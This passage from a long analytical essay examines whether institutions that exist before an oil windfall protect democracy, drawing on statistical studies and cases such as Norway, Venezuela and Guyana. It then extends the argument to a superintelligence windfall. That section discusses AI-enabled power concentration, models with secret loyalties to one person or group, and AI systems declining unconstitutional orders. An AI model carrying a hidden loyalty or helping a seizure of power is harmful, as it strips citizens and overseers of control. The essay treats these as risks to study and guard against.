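Victor Menaldo reverses the usual explanation in *The Institutions Curse* (2016). He argues that governments with weak institutions turn to oil and minerals for money because they have trouble raising ordinary taxes. Weak institutions then cause both the dependence on resources and the bad politics, and a researcher who sees the two together may wrongly blame the resources for the politics.

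When researchers measure oil dependence as a share of government revenue, the result also depends on how well the government collects other taxes. Suppose two governments each receive 100 a year from oil. One has a good tax service and collects 400 from the rest of the economy, while the other collects 25. Oil provides 20 percent of revenue in the first country and 80 percent in the second. A study that uses these percentages will find that oil dependence goes with weak government, even if oil did nothing to weaken it.

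Herb similarly argues that measures such as oil's share of exports reflect poverty as much as oil. Norway's resource income per head is not far below that of Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE. Its low resource dependence in the 1990s was therefore partly due to how much else its economy produced.

Using income per head does not completely remove the problem, because a country's oil production also depends on government decisions about whether to explore, what terms to offer and how fast to extract. Sarah Brooks and Marcus Kurtz argue in *Oil and Democracy* (2016) that oil wealth partly reflects a country's earlier economic development, especially its industrialisation, so it is a mistake to treat oil as independent of everything else about the country.

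The Saudi king signed his first concession reluctantly, when he was short of money, which fits Menaldo's argument. But the amount of oil under Kuwait did not depend on how well the al-Sabah collected taxes. Gulf oil was so plentiful and cheap to extract that foreign companies would have wanted it under almost any government. Menaldo's argument therefore better explains why Gulf rulers signed concessions than why they became so rich.

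Weak institutions and dependence on oil can also reinforce each other. Wiens (2013) built a formal model in which resource wealth helps harmful institutions persist. A government that cannot tax may turn to oil, then never learn to tax because oil provides the revenue it needs. In that case weak institutions came first, but the windfall still made them harder to change.

### What else set Norway apart

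Norway and the Gulf differed in much more than whether oil or elections came first. Blanco and colleagues note that when companies found oil in the Middle East and North Africa, mostly between 1930 and 1965, the region had very little schooling, few large cities and weak states. The other entries in the table are widely documented.

| | Norway | Gulf monarchies | How it might matter |
|---|---|---|---|
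| Income before oil | Already high by world standards | Low, and falling where pearls had been the main trade | Rich democracies rarely collapse |
| Education | Nearly all adults could read | Few people had been to school | Officials and voters can follow what the government does |
| Other industry | Shipping, metals, fish, hydropower | Trade, pearls, dates, pilgrims | The state has other taxpayers |
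| Oilfields | Under the North Sea | Mostly on land, and cheap to exploit | Offshore work needs engineers and shipyards |
| Terms | Drawn up from 1965, and tightened in the 1970s | Mostly set in the 1930s | Later governments could learn from other producers |
| Security | A NATO member since 1949 | Britain protected the rulers, and the United States later became the main ally | A secure state has less need of a strongman |
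| Neighbours | Mostly democracies | Mostly autocracies | Political ideas and pressure cross borders |

Smith and Waldner point to another difference that early studies of the region emphasised. The Arabian Peninsula had no peasantry or class of large landowners, and little in the way of a state before the middle of the twentieth century. It therefore mostly lacked the groups whose bargains with kings had produced parliaments in parts of Europe.

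Some of these differences explain less than they seem to. Equatorial Guinea's oil is also offshore, but foreign companies supplied the skills the country lacked, and the president's family kept the money. Its large finds came in the 1990s, so the government could have copied the terms used by Norway or any other country. Security concerns do not always have the same political effect either, because the Iraqi threat helped persuade Kuwait's emir to create a parliament.

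Income and education are much harder to dismiss. In *Democracy and Development* (2000), Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that no democracy broke down between 1950 and 1990 at a per capita income higher than Argentina's in 1975. Norway had passed that level by the time its oil money arrived. Its wealth alone was therefore reason to expect its democracy to survive, whatever rules the Storting made about oil.

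Wealth does not, however, explain why Norwegians kept so much of the rent. Denmark was also a rich democracy, yet it gave a single company the rights to its whole seabed. The Storting's laws, taxes and ownership stakes account for much of what the Norwegian public received, and a government that voters could not remove would have had less reason to insist on them. But Norway's courts and civil service may have contributed to its earlier growth, and its schools helped to produce the officials who ran the oil policy. With so few comparable cases, we cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

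### What the institutions-first claim must show

According to the institutions-first claim, checks on government that exist before a windfall should survive it and let citizens control how the state uses the money. In countries without such checks, the windfall should make them harder to create.

Herb's estimates and the regional comparisons cast doubt mainly on the prediction about countries that lack checks. If the Gulf monarchies would have been autocratic without oil, then oil did not deprive their citizens of political power, and it gave them income they might not otherwise have had. These studies do not undermine the prediction about Norway, because they do not show that a strong parliament loses control when the money arrives.

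Defenders of the claim need to show that a windfall affected countries differently when they had similar incomes, schooling and industry but different checks. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) is one study of how the effect varies with the kind of government. A 2015 study by Luc Désiré Omgba, which Blanco and colleagues discuss, comes closer to testing the order of events. Among 35 oil exporters, it found higher democracy scores where more time had passed between independence and the start of oil production. But a country can be independent for a century without elections, so this is only indirect evidence about checks.

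Those who think the order of arrival is the cause need to say how strong a check on executive power must be, since the closure of Kuwait's assembly disproves the claim that any parliament older than the windfall is enough.

Menaldo, Smith and Waldner attack the idea of a resource curse, but they partly support the institutions-first claim because they treat earlier politics as more important than oil. Menaldo holds that weak institutions come before dependence on oil. Smith and Waldner argue that oil's effects depend on a country's institutions and the groups supporting its government, not all of which oil created. But if oil itself does little harm, a country that lacks checks on power can build them about as easily after a windfall as before, so it has less reason to build them before the oil money arrives.

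Norway's other advantages are a stronger objection to the claim that the order of arrival is the cause. If wealth and schooling were the main causes of Norway's outcome, a poor country with a strong parliament could not expect the same result.

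## What windfalls have done to democracies and to autocracies

If the institutions-first claim is right, the same windfall should affect a democracy and an autocracy differently. Several studies have compared the two, and most find that oil makes an autocracy less likely to become a democracy, while democracies usually stay democratic. The result for autocracies rests on dozens of countries, but the result for democracies is much less secure because few of them have received a windfall that was large compared with the rest of their economy.

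### The first large test

Early studies of oil and democracy mostly dealt with Middle Eastern countries, nearly all of them autocracies, so they could not show whether oil made a difference. In 2001 Ross widened the comparison to 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured democracy with Polity, an index that rates how countries choose their leaders and how far other bodies limit those leaders' power, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. He related each country's score to its fuel exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. He controlled for the country's previous score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and its membership of the OECD, then a club of mostly rich countries.

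He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria lowered a country's score by 1.5 points. Exports of metals and other minerals did similar harm, but exports of food and other farm goods, which produce little rent, did not.

Ross proposed three mechanisms. The *rentier effect* includes the tax argument, but the government can also spend heavily to keep citizens content and use the money to keep independent organisations from forming. In the *repression effect*, the government pays for soldiers and police who can stop those who still demand a say. The *modernisation effect* works through people's jobs rather than through government action. Economic growth usually moves people into skilled jobs, where they get used to making their own decisions and can bargain with those in power, but an oil boom can make a country rich without creating many such jobs.

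His tests gave each mechanism some support but left most of oil's effect unexplained. Allowing for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on income, profits, goods and services reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent, while allowing for military spending reduced it by only 6 percent. Countries with a larger share of their workers in industry were more democratic, but he found only weak evidence that oil kept people out of such jobs.

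The study also had a more basic weakness. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Haber and Menaldo later based their case against the resource curse on comparisons of that kind.

Ross did not estimate separate effects for democracies and autocracies. The closest he came was a calculation for a country of 20 million people that begins to export $10 billion of oil a year. It would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income before the find had been $800 per person, and 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. He added that large finds had done no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. But he did not separately test the difference between rich and poor countries, which follows from the form of his equation because the same oil makes up a smaller share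 of a larger economy. Even if the difference is real, it would not show whether Norway's income or its parliament protected its democracy.

### Measuring democracies and autocracies separately

Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, compared countries by the size and timing of their oil discoveries because a government can influence how much oil its country exports but not how much drillers find. He estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades.

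The harm appeared among countries that were already undemocratic. According to Blanco and colleagues' summary of his results, those that made major discoveries ended up about 10 percentage points below the trend for undemocratic countries that did not. He found no such difference among countries that were already at least partly democratic.

The main weakness is that Tsui's estimates become less precise when he measures oil per person. Ten billion barrels amount to 10,000 for each person in a country of one million, but only 100 for each person in a country of 100 million. If oil strengthens rulers by letting them abolish taxes and buy support, the amount per person should matter most. Tsui suggests that politicians may care more about the total.

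Discoveries also depend on where governments allow companies to search, so Cassidy (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, instead used the location of sedimentary basins, the rock formations in which oil can form. He found that oil production impedes democracy and slows the growth of a state's ability to tax. A weak government may be keener to drill, but it has no control over where the basins are, so his result answers part of Menaldo's argument that weak institutions come first. However, the result is an average for all countries and does not separate democracies from autocracies.

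A democracy score can also rise from 2 to 4 while the country remains a dictatorship. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, avoided this problem by classifying each of 166 countries as a democracy or an autocracy in every year from 1816 to 2006. Their data contain 121 changes from autocracy to democracy and 72 in the other direction. They measured a country's dependence on resources as its income from oil, gas, coal and metals divided by its GDP (the value of everything it produces in a year). Their model allowed the effect of dependence to differ between countries that had been democracies the year before and those that had been autocracies.

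Their model works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The effect of dependence on the natural logarithm of the odds that a country will be a democracy next year is:

for an autocracy: −5.13 × dependence

for a democracy: (−5.13 + 4.88) × dependence = −0.25 × dependence

Suppose resource income rises from 5 to 10 percent of GDP, so that dependence rises by 0.05. In the model, this multiplies an autocracy's odds of becoming a democracy by e^(−5.13 × 0.05), or 0.77, so a 5 percent chance falls to 3.9 percent. The same rise multiplies a democracy's odds of remaining one by 0.99, so a 1 percent chance of breaking down rises to 1.01 percent.

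For autocracies, the small yearly effects add up. Wiens and colleagues calculate that a permanent rise in resource income from 5 to 6.25 percent of GDP in a country like Egypt would cut its chance of being a democracy ten years later by nearly a third.

The estimate for democracies is close to zero but imprecise. If we treat the results for the two groups as independent, the published standard errors are consistent with a windfall worth a quarter of GDP doubling a democracy's yearly risk of breakdown. The data include no highly dependent democracy that could test this, because every country whose resource income averaged at least 25 percent of GDP was an autocracy. Norway is in the low-dependence group.

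Few governments can cause a commodity boom, so world prices provide another test. Caselli and Tesei found that windfalls had no effect on the political system of democracies, while autocracies became more autocratic. The change was significant in moderately entrenched autocracies and close to zero in deeply entrenched ones. Kuwait fits the finding for moderately entrenched autocracies, because its emir closed a working assembly three years after the price jump of 1973. The finding for deeply entrenched autocracies is harder to interpret, because Saudi Arabia was already so near the autocratic end of the scale that its score could hardly fall, even if the king used the money to make himself harder to remove.

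Bergougui and Murshed (2020), in *Revisiting the oil and democracy nexus*, studied 95 developing countries from 1932 to 2014 and found that oil's effect on democracy depended on the rule of law, which is a check on power besides elections. They measured oil both per person and as a share of GDP. Oil per person did not hinder democracy in any of their five groups of countries, and in some cases it may have helped. This fits the criticism that oil's share of GDP partly reflects how little else a country produces. The sample leaves out rich countries, so we cannot use it to explain what protected Norway.

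### Two democracies in a sample of twelve

The *synthetic control method*, which Liou and Musgrave used to study the 1973 oil price jump, compares an oil country with a weighted average of countries that did not experience the event. The researcher chooses the weights so that this average matches the oil country's earlier democracy score and characteristics such as income, schooling and industry. Any gap that then opens between the two is the estimated effect. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher repeats the exercise on countries that had no such event and checks how often an equally large gap appears.

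Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, built substitutes for 15 developing countries and dropped three countries they could not match well. They used the year in which a country's oil discoveries peaked as the event, reasoning that leaders would then start to shut out rivals for the remaining oil unless democratic institutions prevented it. Most of the 12 countries ended up less democratic than their substitutes. On Polity's original scale, from −10 to 10, Cameroon scored −4 while its substitute reached 6.

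India and Colombia, the only two with high democracy scores before the peak, showed no significant effect. This is the result most relevant to the institutions-first claim, but two countries are very little evidence, and neither had a large windfall by Gulf standards. In the years before the peak, natural resource income averaged about 2 percent of India's economy and 7 percent of Colombia's.

The substitutes are also questionable. India's consists mostly of Japan and Costa Rica, which were far richer, and Colombia's is 88 percent Spain. Brazil's is 83 percent Portugal. After Brazil's oil discoveries peaked in 1975, the country fell behind its substitute and caught up about ten years later. But Portugal had overthrown its dictatorship in 1974, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

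### When oil production falls

If oil money keeps autocrats in power, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil and gas output per person peaked and then declined for at least ten years. They used V-Dem's 0-to-1 electoral democracy index to compare each country with its own past and with the trend among the other producers.

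Before the peak, the countries' scores followed that trend. Fifteen years after the peak, they had risen by about 0.09 relative to the trend. The rise was about 0.13 in countries that peaked after 1980, when governments were collecting more of the rent. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries had gained by this measure.

Other changes fit the idea that rulers had been relying on the money. In the 27 countries with data, government revenue fell by about 10 percent of GDP within ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Political killings and torture by government agents did not increase, and after about a decade they declined.

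The gains look smaller when compared with countries that had no oil. Producers that peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind those countries in democracy before the peak. Afterwards the gap stopped growing, but the producers remained much less democratic.

The Gulf countries are also odd examples of decline, because their governments were becoming richer at the time. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia peaked in barrels per person between 1972 and 1974, just as the oil price was rising fourfold. Andersen and colleagues removed these three and ten other countries whose peaks coincided with a major event, such as a coup or a war, and their main result held.

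Citizens who have no checks on their government when the oil arrives may therefore gain some later, once the government needs their taxes again. But this can take a long time. Saudis still have no such checks 87 years after the country began exporting oil in 1939.

### Windfalls that leave elections in place

A windfall can change how a democracy works without ending it. Studies that only record whether a country is a democracy will miss such changes, but studies within a single country can detect them.

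Brazil's federal government pays each town a grant that jumps at fixed population thresholds. A town with 10,200 people gets about a third more than one with 10,100, although the two are otherwise likely to be similar. In a 2013 study, Fernanda Brollo and three co-authors used these jumps to measure how extra money affects local politics. According to Masi and Ricciuti, Brollo and her co-authors found that the windfalls increased corruption, helped incumbents and lowered the quality of politicians.

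Suppose a mayor has a budget of 100, steals 5 and spends 95 on services. If the budget rises to 130, he can steal 20 and still spend 110. Voters who can see their new clinic but not the town's accounts may think he is doing a better job. Elections alone don't solve this problem, because voters need auditors or a local press to tell them how much money the town received.

These grants were not oil money, but studies of towns that do receive oil money had similar results. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that the money brought little improvement in public services or living standards. Bergougui and Murshed report that Rikhil Bhavnani and Noam Lupu found resource revenue did the most harm where a town's institutions were weak. Because Brazilian towns share a national constitution and electoral system, the second result is some of the better evidence that the effect of a windfall depends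 on institutions.

In 2008, Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe made a similar comparison of the American states, using 73 years of data. States that depended more on natural resources had slower economic growth and less competitive politics. Louisiana was one of the two states they examined closely. Its governor from 1928, Huey Long, taxed the oil companies to pay for free schoolbooks and built an organisation that dominated the state's politics for years.

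But Louisiana and Texas, the other state in the study, had been under one-party rule since before oil mattered much, because their governments had stopped most Black citizens from voting. Oil may have helped the ruling party without being the reason it had no serious rival. The federal government also limited what a governor could do, while a national leader with oil money has no government above him.

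### Venezuela's two booms

Venezuela is the best-known democracy to have failed after an oil boom, but it does not fit any theory neatly, because oil came four decades before lasting democracy and did not prevent it. The country began exporting oil in 1917 under the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez. Soldiers or their chosen successors held power until 1958, except for three years in the 1940s when elected politicians and their allies governed. That year, a revolt removed the last military ruler, and the main parties agreed to respect the result of the next election.

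Venezuela had been a democracy for 15 years when oil prices jumped in 1973. The government's oil income roughly tripled in a year. Congress let the new president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, make economic policy by decree for a year, which loosened one of the checks on him just as he had the most money to spend. His government nationalised the oil industry, expanded state companies and borrowed heavily abroad.

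Venezuela's democracy survived the boom but came under much more strain when the money ran short. The currency collapsed in 1983, soldiers killed hundreds of people during riots over price rises in 1989, and officers attempted two coups in 1992. Yet the main checks on the president were still working twenty years after the windfall. In 1993 the Supreme Court and the Senate forced Pérez, then in a second term, out of office over a misused secret fund.

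Hugo Chávez, who had led the first of the 1992 coup attempts, won the presidency in 1998, when oil was cheap. The next year his supporters dominated an assembly that wrote a new constitution, sidelined Congress and dismissed many judges. Oil prices rose strongly only after that. Chávez took control of the state oil company after a strike in 2002–03 and spent much of its income on popular programmes outside the ordinary budget. His allies enlarged the Supreme Court in 2004, and in 2009 voters approved an end to term limits. After the opposition won the legislature in 2015, under Chávez's successor Nicolás Maduro, the court stripped the legislature of most of its powers.

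Supporters of the institutions-first claim can point out that Chávez weakened the checks before the second boom gave him the money to govern without them. But those checks were already in place when the first boom began, and the debts it left helped discredit the parties that upheld them. At the least, checks have to survive both a windfall and the fall in revenue that follows. Studies that test for harm soon after prices rise would miss a decline that took thirty years.

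### How oil might steady a democracy

The political scientist Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can promote either authoritarianism or democracy, through different mechanisms. In a very unequal country, the rich may support a coup because they expect a poor majority to vote to tax them heavily or seize their property. Oil can promote democracy there by giving the government another source of money, so the rich have less to fear from majority rule.

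Suppose voters want public spending of 40, and without oil the government would raise 30 of it by taxing the rich. If the rich would lose 20 from the disorder and repression of a coup, they gain by backing one to avoid the tax. With 25 of oil income, the government needs only 5 from them, so they would lose more from a coup than from the tax.

Venezuela fits this argument quite well between 1958 and the 1980s, when its rich had less to fear from voters than the rich in much of Latin America. Its later crises came as oil income fell and the government had to impose cuts.

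Wider evidence gives the argument some support. Blanco and colleagues describe a statistical review of 29 studies, which found that oil had a small negative effect on democracy overall. The effect was more negative in the Middle East and North Africa, but positive in Latin America. They also cite a warning that later resource booms there seem to have weakened press freedom and the rule of law.

Dunning's mechanism requires a wealthy class separate from the state. In the Gulf, the ruling families controlled the oil and merchants depended on them for contracts, so there were few independent rich people whose fear of redistribution oil revenue could ease. Under this mechanism, voters also have less than full control, because democracy survives partly by leaving private fortunes alone.

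### How many democracies have been tested

About six established democracies have had a very large windfall, if "established" means that voters have had the power to replace the government for at least ten years and "very large" means that the windfall raised resource income to at least a tenth of GDP. The dates are public record, but the choice of countries involves some judgment.

| | Elected government since | Windfall | Outcome by 2026 |
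|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1884 | Oil, from the 1970s | Still a democracy |
| Venezuela | 1958 | Oil prices, 1973 and the 2000s | Lost its democracy after the second boom |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 1962 | Oil prices, 1973 | Still a democracy |
| Chile | 1990 | Copper prices, from about 2004 | Still a democracy |
| Mongolia | 1990 | Coal and copper, from about 2010 | Still a democracy |
| Guyana | 1992 | Oil, from 2019 | Still a democracy |

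Botswana is not on the list because it found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence. It has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 its ruling party lost power for the first time. Britain, Canada and the United States have produced far more oil than most countries on the list, but oil made up a smaller share of their economies.

The large statistical studies contain even fewer such cases. In Ross's ranking, fuel exports exceeded a tenth of GDP in 17 countries, of which only Venezuela and Norway were democracies at the time. Trinidad, one of the few democracies to survive a very large windfall, might have been a third, but Ross set its oil exports to almost zero because it also re-exports oil from its neighbours.

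Six cases are enough to reject the idea that a very large windfall quickly destroys most established democracies, but too few to show that such windfalls are safe. If they eventually destroyed two in every five of these democracies, a group of six would still contain no more than one failure about 23 percent of the time. Mongolia and Guyana have also had less time to fail than Venezuela, which remained a democracy for decades after its first boom.

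Chile and Trinidad were better off than most developing countries, so income may have protected them, as it may have protected Norway. Mongolia and Guyana are closer to the most important case for the institutions-first claim, which is a fairly poor country that already had working elections.

Guyana's windfall is by far the largest of the six relative to its population, and the country now produces more oil per resident than Kuwait. Production began in December 2019. After the March 2020 election, officials announced results that a recount later contradicted, and the president left office only in August, after months of court cases and foreign pressure. Much of the government's windfall has yet to arrive because Guyana's main oil contract lets the companies take up to three quarters of the revenue to recover their costs before they share the profit with the state.

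## The argument for checks before a superintelligence windfall

Guyanese voters could already replace their government when the oil money began to arrive. Some writers on AI believe that today's democracies face a far larger windfall, and that citizens should secure checks on whoever will control it while they still can. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI may come to do most paid work, so that most income no longer depends on people working.
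2. The controller of that AI then needs citizens less and has less reason to share power with them.
3. A controller may still give citizens money and services, but can withdraw them if no check prevents it.
4. Checks are far harder to win after the windfall than before it.
5. So if citizens are to receive power as well as income, the checks must exist first.

Few of these writers defend every step. They disagree about how likely AI is to replace most work, and some doubt that early checks would be enough.

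### From work to power

Drago and Laine (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They imagine a company in 2030 that can replace a junior employee with an AI system that costs $10,000 a year and works faster and better. The company stops hiring beginners, then dismisses staff from the bottom upwards to avoid being undercut by competitors that do the same. As other companies follow, income moves from workers to the owners of AI. Drago and Laine therefore think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any job a person can, will resemble oil more than the plough. A plough makes a farm worker more productive, while oil brings in money that hardly depends on most people's work.

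Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion from national accounts. Workers have received around 60 percent of American income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People therefore shape the economy through their work and their purchases. If AI takes over the work, they lose their wages. They also lose much of their spending unless governments redistribute far more than they do now. This could happen gradually, without a coup or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

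Nobody knows whether a superintelligence windfall will come. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. When the question was about all human occupations, the date was 2116, so the answers depended heavily on the wording. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, calls his own scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Even a modest chance of losing power permanently, though, may be reason enough to prepare.

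Citizens have power because they can vote, but also because the state depends on them for labour, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments working for their people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that even a dictator relies on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon him. A dictator with an army and civil service of obedient AI systems would no longer need these supporters.

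AI could make rulers even less dependent on their people than oil did. Oil freed the Gulf's rulers from taxing their people, but they still needed relatives to run ministries and soldiers to guard them, which is why Abu Dhabi's ruling family could replace Sheikh Shakhbut. Oil production also declines eventually, and Andersen, Hamang and Ross found that producers tended to become more democratic when it did. The Intelligence Curse points out that AI cannot run out as oil can, so citizens who lost power to the owners of AI might never get that second chance.

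### Why benefits might not last

The Gulf is the main example for the third premise. The Intelligence Curse draws on the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt and otherwise tend to keep the money. Drago and Laine accept this history but doubt that it offers citizens much security, because a ruler who has bought off his opponents can return to repression later. They also expect AI to help governments detect opposition early, and cheap armed drones to make an uprising hopeless.

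80,000 Hours gives a similar reason why citizens could not easily win checks afterwards. If machines do all the work and all the fighting, people cannot press their demands by withholding labour or threatening force. A dictator's death might not help them, since the AI systems that ran his government could keep carrying out his wishes. And if one government dominated the world, its ruler would have no foreign enemies, and so would lack the motive that, in Herb's account, led Kuwait's emir to accept a parliament.

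MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that, before anyone has superintelligence, each country has a reason to agree to share the gains because it does not know whether it will win the race. Once a country has won, it no longer has that reason.

A simple model shows how quickly the opportunity can close. Suppose two countries compete for resources worth 100 units, and the winner takes everything. Each extra unit matters less to a country than the one before, so we let the value of x units be √x. A country with probability p of winning can expect a value of p × √100, or 10p, if it refuses to share. It will accept a guaranteed share s if

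√s ≥ 10p, so s ≥ 100p²

| A country's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Most it would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 80% | 64 | 36 |
| 95% | 90 | 10 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

When the leading country has an 80 percent chance, its rival has a 20 percent chance and would accept as little as 4 units. Any division that gives the rival between 4 and 36 units makes both better off. If the leader's chance rises to 95 percent, it will concede no more than 10 units.

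The same reasoning applies within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly all Americans would now agree that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. Those who later discover they could be in that group will have a reason to change their minds.

The model explains why a country would sign an agreement, but not why the winner would keep it. An early agreement can check the winner only if somebody can still enforce it after the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries might build automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty, though they admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

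In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine come closest to making the full argument. They stress that Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil, and they expect autocracies to succumb once AI replaces human labour. They call democracy "likely a necessary precondition" for avoiding this. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti's study of oil discoveries, which included only two countries with high democracy scores. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence.

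### Poverty is not powerlessness

Some of this literature treats powerless people as if they must also be poor. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models, which companies often sell by the token, a small piece of text. To show what happens when a state no longer depends on its citizens' work, they say that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty".

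Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman do not live in abject poverty. The World Bank classifies both as high-income countries, and the United Nations Development Programme places both in its highest category of human development. National averages can hide a poor majority, as they do in Equatorial Guinea, so child deaths are a better test. According to figures from Eibl and Hertog that The Intelligence Curse quotes, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. Recent UN estimates for Saudi Arabia are also below ten per thousand. Countries could hardly achieve such low rates if most families lacked food, clean water and clinics. These figures do not show how many Saudis and Omanis are poor, but they are very hard to reconcile with abject poverty for most citizens.

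Drago and Laine quote the figures for Oman, but they too describe the resource curse mainly as a failure to raise living standards. Their leading example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals. Because those minerals are untapped, they have not yet produced any income, and decades of war and misrule would have kept people poor anyway.

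The Intelligence Curse also proposes treating it as a warning sign when a government's revenue starts to look like that of a resource-rich state. It puts the share of revenue from oil at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and the share from mining at about a third in the Congo. By this measure Norway and the Congo are almost alike, although Norwegians have both wealth and power and most Congolese have neither. Saudis are much richer than the Congolese, even though their government depends far more on resource revenue.

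Qatar and Oman are evidence against the argument if it predicts that citizens will become poor, but they are among its best examples if it predicts that citizens will lose their say in government or never gain one.

Irwin and colleagues want legislators to pass a token tax before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. The tax could pay for benefits, but a state funded by it would depend on its people's work as little as a state funded by oil does. Citizens would therefore also need some way to control how the government spends the revenue.

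Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are today but lose influence over the economy and the state. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs. Most Gulf citizens are closer to relative disempowerment, though many had little influence to lose.

### What happens when the state stops needing its people

The argument assumes that governments share power because they need their citizens. If so, the checks that exist today may also depend on that need, in which case creating checks early would not preserve them once the need had gone.

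The Intelligence Curse credits Norway's success to "excellent governance alone", but the Norwegian state still needed its people after it found oil. Ordinary taxes still bring in more than half of its revenue, and Norwegians staff its ministries and hospitals and serve in its army. Norway therefore shows only that strong checks can survive a windfall when the state still depends on its citizens. AI may end that dependence, which would make the checks harder to keep.

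Suppose two states each collect 100 a year and spend 50 on benefits for citizens and 50 on officials, police and soldiers. State A raises 70 from ordinary taxes and 30 from AI companies. State B raises 5 from ordinary taxes and 95 from AI companies. Both governments close their parliaments, and all citizens stop paying tax in protest.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue before the protest | 100 | 100 |
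| Ordinary taxes lost | 70 | 5 |
| Revenue left | 30 | 95 |
| Cost of officials, police and soldiers | 50 | 50 |
| **Balance if the government stops all benefits** | **−20** | **45** |

State A cannot pay its soldiers even after it stops every benefit, so it has a strong reason to reopen parliament. State B can stop the benefits and have 45 to spare. State B's citizens started with the same parliament and constitution, but their protest hurts them more than it hurts the government.

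In an oil state like B, soldiers and judges could still refuse to cooperate. Superintelligence might remove that protection too. Kulveit and colleagues describe how elections could continue while politicians came to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens' votes would have less and less effect on what the state did.

The history behind the objection fits Norway only in part. In the usual account, which Trammell and Ho (2026) outline in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution because employers needed skilled workers, and the cities and schools that produced those workers also made it easier for them to organise and strike. The Storting is older than most of Norway's industry, though most Norwegians gained the vote later, as industry and unions grew. Employers'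 dependence on workers may explain why so many people gained power better than it explains why Norway had a parliament.

### Can checks outlast dependence?

Trammell and Ho think the objection may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour it does not value highly, including the disabled, the destitute and especially the elderly. Trammell and Ho argue that such transfers could continue if the people who fund them make one another pay. When one rich person evades tax today, other rich people's taxes fund the courts that pursue him, and they keep paying because the courts would pursue them too.

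The elderly are an imperfect precedent because they vote in large numbers, their working children would object if the state abandoned them, and most workers expect to grow old themselves. A better comparison would be a group that has no votes or useful labour and that few voters expect to join. People with severe disabilities from birth come closer, and many democracies support them, but even they depend on parents, carers and other voters who still have some influence over the state.

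Trammell and Ho accept that citizens might want a stronger guarantee than the cooperation of the rich. They compare proposals by how much control each would give people over the machines that produce the income. Cash payments from the government would give them little control, a state-owned AI wealth fund would give them more, and voting shares of their own would give them more still. Citizens would have the most control if each owned some valuable equipment and had a switch to shut it down.

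The switches would replace the strike by letting citizens of State B shut down the machines behind two thirds of its AI income. A protest would then cost the government another 63, leaving it about 32 when it needs 50, which would put it close to State A's position. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly as an illustration, and they warn of immense risks if citizens could destroy critical infrastructure. A government with a loyal robot army might also seize the switches before anyone used them.

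Other proposals would let AI systems refuse orders, as soldiers can. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance what a system required to obey both the US Constitution and the president should do if the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. They suggest AI could decline to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. 80,000 Hours recommends that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, which would make a system work covertly for one person or group. It also wants legislatures and auditors to have access to the most capable systems, so that no company or president has much better AI than everyone else.

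These checks would not depend on the state needing its citizens' labour, so they answer part of the objection. But they need people to defend them, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, people in authority might remove safeguards that get in their way. It also warns that giving a government more power over AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize control themselves. Norway's rival parties took thirteen years to restrain Statoil, and they might have less time to restrain an AI company or agency.

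### Would a secure controller share anyway?

A ruler who did not need citizens might still be generous to them. 80,000 Hours mentions this possibility but does not find it very persuasive. AI might produce so much that a small gift would make everyone rich, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to jail or torture opponents.

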